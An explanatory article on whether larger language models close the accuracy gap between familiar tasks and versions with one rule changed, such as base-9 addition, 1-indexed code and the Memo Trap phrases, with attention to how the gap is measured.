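# Whether larger language models close the gap between familiar tasks and their counterfactual versions

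## What the gap is and how to compare it across model sizes

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. They often do better on a task in its usual form than in a form with one rule altered. Addition is the standard illustration. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, the same sum is 100: 7 and 2 make nine, so the units column holds 0 and carries 1, and then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. The method of adding column by column is the same in both cases, and only the number at which a column overflows has changed. A model that replies 89 to the base-9 question has given the right answer to a different question. (89 is not even a base-9 numeral, since it contains a 9.)

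In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered one rule in each of eleven familiar tasks. The models they tested, including GPT-4, consistently scored lower on the altered versions. This drop in score is the default-counterfactual gap, and the question here is whether it shrinks as models get larger. Either answer is plausible. A larger model has more capacity to learn addition as a general procedure but, as Wu and colleagues note in the 2024 version of the paper, it also has more capacity to memorize its training text. Researchers worry that models rely on spurious patterns, such as 89 following "27 + 62", which predict the right answer in the training text but fail once the conditions change.

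### Default and counterfactual versions

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function y = f(x, w), where x is the input, w is the set of conditions under which the task is done, and y is the output. When adding two numbers, x is the pair of numbers, w is the base, and y is the sum. The default version of a task uses the conditions that most text about the task takes for granted, such as base 10. The counterfactual version changes one condition, so the correct answers differ but the procedure stays the same. The changed condition only has to be less common than the default, so a model may well have seen base-9 sums in training.

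To test a model, the experimenter writes a prompt that states the task, the input and the conditions, and takes the model's most probable output as its answer. If the model has learned addition in a general form, with the base as a setting, its accuracy should change little when the base changes. If it has instead learned from many base-10 examples which digits tend to follow which sums, its accuracy falls, because that association does not depend on the stated base. A drop therefore suggests that the model uses a procedure tied to the familiar conditions. A model can also work out some sums and recall others, and Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum.

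The argument assumes that the model has understood the changed condition and that the two versions are about equally hard. Experimenters test the first assumption with a comprehension check, a much simpler question about the same condition, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (it is 20). Wu and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly, and it is harder to satisfy than the first.

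### Scoring both versions, or only the changed one

Measuring the gap requires scoring a model on both versions of a task. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, did this with a football database. They wrote 214 question templates and filled in each twice, once from tables of real facts and once from a copy in which they had altered facts such as capitals, stadiums and birth dates. The right answer was always the one in the tables supplied. Each model's accuracy on the altered tables can therefore be compared with its accuracy on the originals.

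Other experiments score only the changed version and offer the memorized default as the wrong answer. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and several of the winning tasks have this form. In one, the model must repeat exactly a sentence containing the misspelling "prios". The experimenters compare only the probabilities that the model assigns to "prios" and "priors", rescaled to sum to one. The Memo Trap test does much the same with famous phrases that have changed endings.

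Accuracy on the counterfactual version alone measures how often a model gives the correct answer instead of the memorized one. If it falls from 50% to 30% as models grow, larger models are giving the memorized answer more often, but without scores on the default version, we can't tell whether the gap has widened.

The baseline also differs. A model that has learned nothing scores 50% by guessing between two options, but would score close to zero on base-9 sums with free answers. A small model that scores 50% has therefore not shown that it can follow the instruction, so a larger model that scores 30% has not lost a skill that the small one had. Random guessing does not produce scores well below 50%, so a model with such a score is favouring the wrong option, perhaps because it memorized that answer.

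Experiments of this kind also depend on correct labels. McKenzie and colleagues note that larger models would almost certainly do worse on a true-or-false quiz with its labels swapped. To check the labels, they had crowd workers answer a sample of at least 50 examples from each winning task. The workers agreed with every sampled label on all four tasks that McKenzie and colleagues attribute to memorized text.

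### What "larger" can mean

Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), the amount of training text, or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). McKenzie and colleagues use "larger" to mean more training compute, whether it comes from more parameters or more data. For one set of Anthropic models, they varied only the data by holding the number of parameters fixed and scoring copies saved at different points in training, from 33.6 million to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Comparing finished models of different sizes mostly varies the number of parameters.

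People also call a newer release "larger", and it often is, but much else changes between releases. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 without knowing the size, architecture or training data of any of them, so ranking the four models cannot isolate the effect of size.

Later stages of training can change the gap substantially even when the number of parameters stays the same. Wang and Liu tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Overall, the untuned model scored 5.1% on the original tables and 0.9% on the altered ones, while the tuned model scored 68.2% and 43.5%, so the gap grew from about 4 points to about 25. A newer release may also have trained on more examples of the changed condition, perhaps including the test itself, since researchers often publish their test data. The gap could then shrink because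 the model had become familiar with base 9 arithmetic, for example, even if its general skill had not improved.

Comparing models within a family, meaning several sizes that one developer built in nearly the same way, removes most of these differences, so a trend within a family is better evidence about size than a comparison of products. Comparing different families by compute does not remove them. McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers balance parameters and data differently, so two models with equal compute may not be alike.

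A comparison between model sizes has to hold the number of attempts fixed, because extra attempts can change the gap as much as scale can. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the final answer, on base-7 and base-10 arithmetic. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, was right on the first attempt for 8% of the problems, but it produced at least one correct answer within 32 attempts for 98%. In base-10 addition, every model produced at least one correct answer to every problem, at every length from one digit to ten. The smallest model's gap on three-digit sums is therefore only 2 points when one correct answer in 32 attempts is enough.

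### Three measures that can disagree

Even with both accuracies in hand and a clean family of models, "the gap shrinks" is ambiguous. An invented example shows why.

| Model | Default accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Difference | Relative loss | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 50% | 3.5 |
| Medium | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 44% | 9 |
| Large | 99% | 80% | 19 points | 19% | about 25 |

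The difference is the default accuracy minus the counterfactual accuracy. The relative loss is that difference divided by the default accuracy. The odds ratio is the default odds divided by the counterfactual odds, where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. For the small model, the default odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the counterfactual odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43, so the odds ratio is 3.5.

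The gap widens from the small model to the medium one and then narrows if it is measured as a difference. It shrinks with each increase in model size if measured as relative loss, but grows with each increase, roughly sevenfold overall, if measured as an odds ratio.

The difference is the number of extra errors a user will see per hundred questions after the change, which is what matters in practice. Relative loss is the closest measure of memorization. Suppose that some of a model's correct default answers come from a general procedure and the rest from recall, and that only the procedure still works after the rule changes. The relative loss is then the share of correct default answers that came from recall, which is half for the small model and about a fifth for the large one. This interpretation holds only if the two versions of the task are equally hard.

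A rise from 98% to 99% and a rise from 50% to 67% have about the same odds ratio, because both roughly double the odds. This helps when the models being compared have very different accuracies, but it makes the measure sensitive to small changes in accuracy near 100%. If the large model had scored 97% on the default version instead of 99%, its odds ratio would be about 8, below the medium model's 9, and the gap would appear to shrink from the medium model to the large one.

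The same disagreement appears in real data. Wang and Liu tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on three levels of question. The three measures below are calculated from the models' accuracies.

| Questions | 2B: original / altered | 9B: original / altered | Difference in points, 2B to 9B | Relative loss, 2B to 9B | Odds ratio, 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
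| Lookup in one table (61) | 80.3% / 65.6% | 98.4% / 96.7% | 14.8 to 1.6 | 18% to 2% | 2.1 to 2.0 |
| Lookup across tables (79) | 63.3% / 34.2% | 89.9% / 69.6% | 29.1 to 20.3 | 46% to 23% | 3.3 to 3.9 |
| Comparisons and dates across tables (74) | 43.2% / 35.1% | 66.2% / 55.4% | 8.1 to 10.8 | 19% to 16% | 1.4 to 1.6 |

Relative loss falls at every level, while the odds ratio hardly changes or rises. The bottom row is weak evidence either way, because its two gaps are six and eight questions out of 74, and each has a standard error of about 8 points if the two accuracies are treated as independent. The middle row is stronger evidence. There the larger model clearly loses a smaller share of its accuracy on the original tables, though still more than a fifth. Any claim that a gap has shrunk should include the measure used and the two accuracies behind it.

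### Ceilings and floors

Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so easy questions can hide a gap completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini answered all the easy, one-table questions correctly on both the original and the altered tables, a gap of zero. On the hardest questions in the same test, its accuracy fell from 77.0% on the original tables to 58.1% on the altered ones.

Comparisons across number bases have the same limit. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four successive OpenAI models on problems in base 10 and in other bases. The two most advanced, GPT-4o and o1-mini, solved every problem in both conditions. This is good evidence that the familiar base no longer mattered for problems of that difficulty, but perfect scores can't show whether a gap would appear on longer or harder ones.

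The ceiling also matters when only the default score has reached it. The default score can't rise any further, so every improvement on the counterfactual version narrows the difference. This is partly what happens in the last step of the invented example, where the default score had 10 points left to gain and the counterfactual score had 50. Harder items, such as longer sums, lower both scores and give them room to rise.

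At the other end, a model may score so low on the original task that it has little room to drop. On lookup across tables, Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 10.1% on the original tables and 7.6% on the altered ones, while the 3-billion version scored 30.4% and 16.5%. The gap was 2.5 points for the smaller model and about 14 for the larger, but the smaller model was hardly more faithful to the tables. It answered only eight questions correctly on the original tables and six on the altered ones. Wang and Liu therefore say the gap is most meaningful when a model already does reasonably well on the original database. On yes-or-no questions, guessing scores about 50%, so the range in which a gap can appear is half as wide.

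Because of these limits, the gap in points tends to be small for very weak and very strong models, and can be large only for those in between. The gap may therefore grow and then shrink across a series of models that simply improve on both versions.

### When the changed version is simply harder

The remaining problem is that the counterfactual version of a task may be harder than the default. Wu and colleagues raise this about their own tests. Their clearest example asks models for the nth note of a well-known melody, either in its usual key or in another. For another key, a model might recall the tune in the usual key and then transpose the note, which takes two steps instead of one.

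Suppose a model carries out each of these steps correctly with probability p, so that it scores p on the default version and p × p on the counterfactual one. At p = 20% the scores are 20% and 4%, a gap of 16 points. The gap grows to 25 points at p = 50%, where the scores are 50% and 25%, then shrinks to 9 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. Over the same range, the relative loss, which here equals 1 − p, falls from 80% to 1%, and the odds ratio falls from 6 to about 2. A researcher who plotted these scores against model size would see the gap widen and then almost close, and might conclude that larger models had stopped relying on memorized answers, even though only the reliability of each step had changed.

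Wu and colleagues reply in part that a model could also store the melody as a series of intervals and read it off directly in any key, so using the two-step route may itself be a sign that the model is fitted too closely to the original key. This is a fair point about one model at one time, but it doesn't help much in comparing model sizes, because a larger model could still close the gap by carrying out the same two steps more reliably.

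Arithmetic is better matched, though not perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have more digits on average and that base 11 uses an extra digit symbol. They also kept only base-9 sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model cannot answer correctly by adding in base 10. This adds another imbalance, because every base-9 item needs at least one carry, whereas about a quarter of randomly drawn two-digit sums in base 10 need none.

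Small differences of this sort can have large effects. Liu and colleagues found that after 32 attempts, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters had failed to solve 6% of three-digit multiplication problems in base 7 and 74% of four-digit ones.

The word "counterfactual" can also mislead, because some researchers use it for a different kind of problem. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests models on programs and mathematics problems where the model must first work back from an observed outcome to the conditions behind it, and then determine what would have happened under a change. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the coding problems that only required them to apply a change, but solved fewer than half when they also had to work backwards. The added step is enough to explain this gap, so the gap is not evidence of a memorized default.

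One way to separate the two explanations is to look at the wrong answers. They should scatter if the task is merely harder, but match the default answer if the model is falling back on memory, such as 89 for the base-9 sum, or 11 for 5 + 6 in base 7, where the right answer is 14. Wang and Liu read the explanations for changed predictions and found that many relied on real-world facts instead of the values in the table. They left counting how many wrong answers match the original database to future work. Their gaps therefore probably reflect both causes, in unknown proportions.

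## Eleven familiar tasks with one rule changed

In 2023, Wu and colleagues ran their eleven tasks on four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (both March versions), Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM-2. The prompts contained no worked examples. They asked most questions both with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step", which makes a model write a chain of thought before it answers.

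The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with that instruction, except for program writing, where Wu and colleagues did not use it. Where a task has several changed versions, the last column gives their average accuracy.

| Task | Default version | Counterfactual version | GPT-4, default | GPT-4, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 (also 8, 11 and 16) | 98.2% | 38.6% (base 9) |
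| Predicting a program's output | Python, which numbers list positions from 0 | The same language, numbering from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing a program | Python | The same language, numbering from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Finding the main verb and subject | English word order | Five other orders | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that contradict it, such as "All corgis are reptiles" | 98.8% | 82.7% |
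| Giving coordinates for objects in a room | North is (0, −1), east is (1, 0) | Six other assignments of the directions | 98.0% | 25.5% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | 86.0% | 50.0% |
| Fingering a guitar chord | Standard tuning | Five altered tunings | 42.5% | 17.3% |
| Naming the nth note of a melody | C major | Other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
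| Completing a set in the card game SET | Usual rules | Rule for the number of symbols inverted | 100% | 61.0% |

Many of the changes are ordinary. The languages MATLAB and R start array indices at 1, musicians retune guitars and transpose melodies, and the swapped chess position occurs in a real variant of the game.

GPT-4 did worse on the changed version of every task, by 7 points (word order) to 73 points (coordinates). It usually kept some of its ability, but in chess it did little better than guessing, which scores 50% because half of the openings were legal. The other models did not always do worse on the changed version. With the step-by-step instruction, Claude found the verb and subject in 51% of normal English sentences and 60% of the reordered ones. On melodies, Claude and PaLM-2 scored about 20% or less in both versions, too low for a gap to appear.

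### Whether the models understood the change

Each task has its own comprehension check. For chess, the model has to say where the knights and bishops start. For drawing, it has to add a line along the top of the canvas, which should move with the rest of the picture when the picture is rotated. When instructed to work step by step, GPT-4 scored at least 87% on every check, so misunderstanding the changed rules explains little of its performance gaps between familiar and counterfactual versions.

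The other models often failed these checks. For base 9, the model has to say which number comes next, half the time after a number ending in 8 and half the time after one ending in 0. A model that counted in base 10 would score 50%, because it would correctly put 21 after 20 but would also put 19 after 18, where base 9 has 20. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%. GPT-3.5 did better in base 9, at 77%, but when predicting a program's output it passed only 26% of the checks with positions starting at 1, compared with 94% with positions starting at 0.

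Wu and colleagues reply that many gaps are too large for this to matter, and that failing such a simple check is itself a sign of dependence on the default. Both points are reasonable for a single model, but the failures are more of a problem when comparing models. If a larger model follows unusual instructions better, its gap will be narrower even if it adds the same way a smaller model does.

### How large the gap was in each model

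The next table compares the four models on four tasks. The prompts again include the step-by-step instruction, except for writing programs. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Task | Model | Default | Counterfactual | Difference in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 9 | GPT-4 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 59.6 | 61% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 99.0% | 9.8% | 89.2 | 90% |
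| | Claude | 98.7% | 0.9% | 97.8 | 99% |
| | PaLM-2 | 82.2% | 0.6% | 81.6 | 99% |
| Writing programs | GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 42.0 | 51% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% | 43.8 | 64% |
| | Claude | 47.6% | 15.7% | 31.9 | 67% |
| | PaLM-2 | 29.2% | 7.4% | 21.8 | 75% |
| Logic | GPT-4 | 98.8% | 82.7% | 16.1 | 16% |
| | PaLM-2 | 88.9% | 74.1% | 14.8 | 17% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 42.0% | 23.4 | 36% |
| | Claude | 40.7% | 17.3% | 23.4 | 57% |
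| SET | GPT-4 | 100% | 61.0% | 39.0 | 39% |
| | Claude | 64.0% | 35.0% | 29.0 | 45% |
| | PaLM-2 | 62.0% | 13.0% | 49.0 | 79% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 37.0% | 7.0% | 30.0 | 81% |

GPT-4 has the smallest relative loss on all four tasks, though on logic it barely differs from PaLM-2. The losses in points don't follow this pattern. For example, PaLM-2 loses the fewest points on writing programs because it could write so few of them in ordinary Python.

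The addition scores come from 1,000 sums in each base. The other tests are much smaller, with 53 programming problems (50 attempts at each), 81 logic problems and 100 SET boards, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

The logic problems also favour GPT-4 by design. Wu and colleagues chose problems whose premises GPT-4 labelled true, and where its label for the conclusion on its own matched the right answer. GPT-4 could therefore solve the default version from common sense, without following the argument. Another model might label the same sentences differently and get less help from them. This selection partly explains GPT-4's default score of 98.8%, and may make its gap look too large compared with those of other models.

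On the full set of 1,204 logic problems, Wu and colleagues estimated how each model's beliefs affected its accuracy. All four models were more accurate when they believed more of the premises, and when their view of the conclusion matched the correct label. If they had worked only from the stated premises, neither factor would have affected their accuracy.

The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 still completed every SET board under the usual rules but only 21% under the changed ones, a gap of 79 percentage points. Adding the instruction cut the gap to 39 points.

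### Why the gap can grow even when better models do better on both versions

In the last three tasks of the table, the four models rank in the same order on both versions. Wu and colleagues report that, for most of their tasks, a model that is stronger on the default version is usually stronger on the counterfactual one. They take this as evidence that some skill carries over, and as a reason to keep using ordinary benchmarks. A similar ranking on both versions does not imply that the gap shrinks as models improve.

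A positive correlation between default and counterfactual accuracy doesn't show whether the gap between them grows or shrinks as default accuracy rises. Suppose that counterfactual accuracy c rises in a straight line with default accuracy d, so that c = a + b × d. Any positive b gives a perfect positive correlation. But the gap, d − c = (1 − b) × d − a, grows with d if b is between 0 and 1, stays the same if b is 1, and shrinks if b is greater than 1.

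Fitting a line to the four models' scores in the table gives a slope b of about 0.6 for writing programs, 0.9 for SET and 1.2 for logic, with a correlation above 0.9 each time. Ten extra points on ordinary Python go with about six on the changed language, so the gap widens by about four. In SET, the same gain widens the gap by about one point, which is close to no change. Ten extra points on the ordinary logic problems go with almost twelve on the changed ones, so the gap narrows by nearly two.

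The relative loss falls in all three tasks as models get better. On the fitted lines, counterfactual accuracy reaches zero at a default accuracy of between 19% and 33%, depending on the task. A model at that point loses all its accuracy when the rule changes, and the share a model keeps grows as its default accuracy rises.

Four models are too few to estimate these slopes reliably, and comparing different products would not isolate the effect of size anyway.

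### The exception in spatial reasoning

The coordinates task reverses the usual pattern. The prompt describes a room with three objects, each against a different wall, and states which coordinates stand for north, south, east and west. The model must place all three objects correctly, and random placement is right about 17% of the time. The six counterfactual versions swap north with south, swap east with west, rotate the directions by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or shuffle them. Wu and colleagues used 100 rooms, and the counterfactual scores below are averages over all six versions.

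| Model | With step-by-step instruction: default / counterfactual | Difference in points | Relative loss | Without it: default / counterfactual | Difference in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0% / 25.5% | 72.5 | 74% | 79.0% / 30.3% | 48.7 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.0% / 33.7% | 48.3 | 59% | 87.0% / 26.5% | 60.5 | 70% |
| Claude | 85.0% / 41.7% | 43.3 | 51% | 86.0% / 44.8% | 41.2 | 48% |
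| PaLM-2 | 84.0% / 66.0% | 18.0 | 21% | 90.0% / 70.0% | 20.0 | 22% |

With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 had the best default score and by far the largest drop. PaLM-2 scored 14 points lower on the default version but dropped much less. GPT-4 restated the changed directions correctly in every answer, so it had not misread the prompt, but it still put the objects in the wrong places.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the models learned different conventions because they were trained on different data. They also suggest inverse scaling as a possible explanation, in which larger models rely more on memorized text. Nobody can test the second explanation on these results without knowing the models' sizes.

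The first has some support. In the default version, y increases downwards, as in most image-processing software. Swapping north and south makes y increase upwards, as in ordinary graphs and plotting libraries such as matplotlib. GPT-4 got 71% of the rooms right after that swap but only 23% after the east–west swap. PaLM-2 scored 95% after the north–south swap, compared with 84% on the default version, so the "changed" convention may have been the familiar one for it.

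PaLM-2's robustness also has limits. It scored between 80% and 95% on the three versions that only reverse directions along their usual axes. When a quarter turn put north and south on the horizontal axis, it scored 38%, though that was still higher than GPT-4's 24% and 13%.

The reversal disappears without the step-by-step instruction. PaLM-2 then has the highest score on both versions and the smallest gap, while GPT-4 has the lowest default score of the four. The instruction raised GPT-4's default accuracy by 19 points and lowered its counterfactual accuracy by 5. The evidence for an exception is therefore one model's response to one prompt, which is weak support for the claim that stronger models generally depend more on familiar conditions.

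### Drawings that stay upright

The drawing task shows more clearly what the wrong answers were. Wu and colleagues turned each rotated drawing back before people judged it. If the model had ignored the instruction to rotate and drawn a house upright, the judges would see the house on its side and mark it wrong. An unrotated ball would still pass, so failing to rotate a drawing lowers the score only for objects that have a right way up.

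With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy on objects with a right way up fell from 93% to 21% when it had to draw them rotated 90 degrees. Its accuracy on the other objects fell only from 76% to 70%. Most of the loss therefore comes from pictures in the wrong orientation, which a model would produce if it fell back on its usual way of drawing a house. If rotation only made drawing harder, accuracy would have fallen sharply in both groups. Rotation also made drawing somewhat harder, since several of the objects that GPT-4 did rotate came out simplified or hard to recognize.

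### Common bases, longer sums and worked examples

Wu and colleagues varied the addition task further to see what affects the gap. All scores below are GPT-4's, and every row except the first uses a chain of thought.

| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, answer only | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Two digits | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
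| Three digits | 56.8% | 32.2% | 87.1% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| Four digits | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Two digits, 1 worked example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| Two digits, 4 worked examples | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| Two digits, 8 worked examples | 99.7% | 85.8% | 100% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| Two digits, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

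On two-digit sums without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses. The other models showed the same tendency wherever their scores were high enough to compare. Familiarity explains this better than difficulty does, because GPT-4 was more accurate in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and is further from base 10.

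Base 11 is a better test than base 16 of whether a model has a general method, because later models may have seen more sums in base 16. The guitar task offers a similar but much weaker comparison. GPT-4 did best in drop-D, the most popular of the altered tunings, with 31 of 120 chords right, but it got 29 right in one of the unusual tunings.

Accuracy fell on longer sums in every base, but it fell least in base 10. Wu and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign of memorization, since a recalled answer does not get harder as the sum gets longer. Slips in individual columns can produce much the same pattern. If a model gets each column right with a fixed probability, its four-digit accuracy should be the square of its two-digit accuracy. That predicts 15% in base 9, and GPT-4 scored 14.6%. In base 10 it predicts 96%, but GPT-4 scored 83.4%, a steeper fall than slips alone would cause. GPT-4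 also could not have memorized most four-digit sums whole, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Slips alone do not explain the result in base 16 either, where the same calculation predicts 55% but GPT-4 scored 9.1%.

Worked examples had the largest effect. Each one shows column addition in the base being tested. For 25 + 68 in base 11, 5 and 8 make 12, so the units digit is 2 with 1 to carry, and 2, 6 and the carried 1 make 9, which gives 92. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because those bases use letters as digits. Sixteen examples closed the gap in base 8 and cut it from 60 points to 11.5 in base 9.

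Wu and colleagues think more examples would probably not close the rest of the gap, because the improvement was levelling off. This is uncertain, since going from 8 examples to 16 still cut the error rate by about a third in bases 11 and 16 and by almost a fifth in base 9, and they did not test more than 16. In the 2024 version of the paper, they conclude that chains of thought and examples generally help but do not close the gap, which is true of their results as a whole but not of base 8.

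GPT-4 could add in base 9 when the prompt showed the method, but it did not reliably use the method unprompted. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so most of its base-9 gap did not come from an inability to add in base 9. If a larger model shows a smaller gap without examples, it may have learned something new, or it may be more likely to use a method that a smaller model could also follow when given examples. Testing both sizes with and without examples would distinguish these explanations.

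### Later models and models of known size

These results come from early-2023 models of undisclosed size, so they cannot settle whether larger models close the gap. Wu and colleagues had access only to the second-largest version of PaLM-2. They also tried open models, whose sizes are public, but those models followed instructions so poorly that their output often contained no recognizable answer.

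That obstacle is mostly gone. The eight open models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 have between 1.5 and 120 billion parameters, and a script could extract their final answers. But as of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the eleven tasks on an open model family of known sizes, or one that reports the gap between the default and counterfactual versions for the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

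The closest reuse of the material is in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), where Yang, Yang and colleagues included 6,000 of the number-base problems in a larger collection and tested GPT-5, Qwen3, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 and other models on it. They split each problem into four stages: naming the causal variables, drawing the links between them, spotting which variable has changed, and working out the new result. At the first stage, GPT-5 scored 88 out of 100 for identifying the variable that can be changed in the arithmetic problems, and Qwen3 scored 76. These scores don't measure the gap, because a model can recognize that the base is what changes and still add wrongly. None of the four stages compares accuracy in base 10 with accuracy in another base.

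Liu and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing base 7 with base 10 on models of known size, although their problems are new and their base-7 prompt states the carrying rule. Base-7 multiplication was still hard for these models, with an average of 40% of problems unsolved after 32 attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved no problems with seven or more digits. The 14-billion version solved 14% of six-digit problems on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. The larger model is clearly more capable, but multiplying numbers this long is difficult in any base, so base-7 results alone cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar base.

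The large gap of 2023 has probably closed for short sums in stronger models, since GPT-4o and o1-mini got perfect scores across number bases. Longer sums can still go wrong, though the single example given here cannot show how often. In *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 used a chain of thought to add 411 and 421200 in base 5 and answered 422211 instead of 422111. Adding the same digits in base 10 gives 421611, so the model had not given the memorized default. It had allowed for the base but got one digit wrong.

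## Famous phrases with a changed ending

In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues held the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Unlike the tests by Wu and colleagues, it covered several model families of known size. The organizers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry met the criteria for the larger prizes, in many cases because it did not show that the failure would matter in real use.

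Training the models took between about 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. The smallest, from Anthropic, has 1.6 million parameters, and the largest, DeepMind's Gopher, has 280 billion. Results came after the contest closed for GPT-4 and for Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters and took more than 10²³ operations to train.

The winning tasks can't show how common such declines are, because entrants looked for them and the organizers kept the tasks that had them. Entrants could test their ideas on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, so the organizers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out tasks that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. This check was useful, but the private-model results were also subject to selection, since a task had to show a decline on some of those models to win. The PaLM and GPT-4 results are more independent because they didn't affect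 which tasks won.

### The Memo Trap task

Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted Memo Trap, a set of 936 items. In most of them, an instruction conflicts with the usual wording of a familiar phrase. A typical prompt is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow'. The two options are "heavy", which is correct, and "fonder", the memorized ending, so guessing scores 50%. The model gets the item right if it gives "heavy" the higher probability.

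In most model families, accuracy fell with every increase in size. The families differ in their training text and details of method, so the effect does not seem to depend on one developer's choices. In Meta's OPT models and PaLM, accuracy rose slightly at the largest sizes, but it was still below 50% at the largest size, compared with above 50% at the smallest. GPT-4 also scored below 50%, and lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues received that result privately, without details of the model, so it extends the trend to a newer model whose size is unknown.

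They also point out a flaw in the task. A model might give "fonder" a high probability as the start of a longer ending that follows the instruction, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". They suggest adding a full stop to each option to rule this out. The example in their paper already has one, so the flaw may affect only some items. It probably explains little of the decline, since a single word is enough to follow the instruction.

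### Misspelled sentences and redefined symbols

Resisting Correction has 7,344 items, in which the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including an odd word. The prompt first shows a few other sentences with exact copies. The odd word may be a misspelling such as "prios", a plural in place of a singular, or a changed word in a famous quotation.

Small models usually copied the word correctly. Larger ones did so less often, though the decline was less regular than on Memo Trap. Accuracy showed signs of recovering at larger sizes in OPT, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla (another DeepMind family, with more training text per parameter), but Chinchilla was the only one of the four whose largest model did better than its smallest.

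Redefine has 1,244 items that give a common symbol or word a new meaning. One tells the model to redefine π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. The results are noisy, but in every model family the largest model scored lower than the smallest. The smallest model scored above 50% in every family, while the largest scored 50% or lower in more than half of them, including Chinchilla and PaLM. A score near 50% is a milder failure than the low scores on Memo Trap.

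The decline with size on Resisting Correction was stronger in two series of models trained to follow instructions, although such training might be expected to help with a request as simple as repeating a sentence. Anthropic trained its RLHF series to maximize a predicted score for human approval, and OpenAI trained its FeedME series on model-written answers that people rated highly. The format may have affected the Anthropic result, because those models are meant to be prompted with a dialogue and the test did not use one. People may also prefer assistants that fix typos, so their ratings may have rewarded the habit, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test this.

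Worked examples did not reliably remove the declines either. They raised accuracy at every size for Anthropic's pretrained models on Memo Trap and for Gopher on Redefine, but accuracy still fell as the models got larger, at least towards the top of the size range. On Resisting Correction, a few examples helped the Anthropic, Gopher and Chinchilla models, but accuracy fell again at the two largest numbers of examples.

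### The strong-prior explanation

McKenzie and colleagues attribute these declines to a conflict between what the model learned in pretraining (the initial stage of learning to predict text) and the information in the prompt. When the two disagree, larger models seem to give more weight to what they learned, which makes it a "strong prior". They argue that this conflict also explains why larger models do worse on programs in which two Python functions have swapped names.

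The explanation requires that larger models memorize more and that memorization causes wrong answers when the familiar text changes. There is good evidence for both. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that larger models memorized more of their training text than smaller ones. It counted a passage as memorized if a model reproduced the passage's true continuation when choosing the most likely token at each step.

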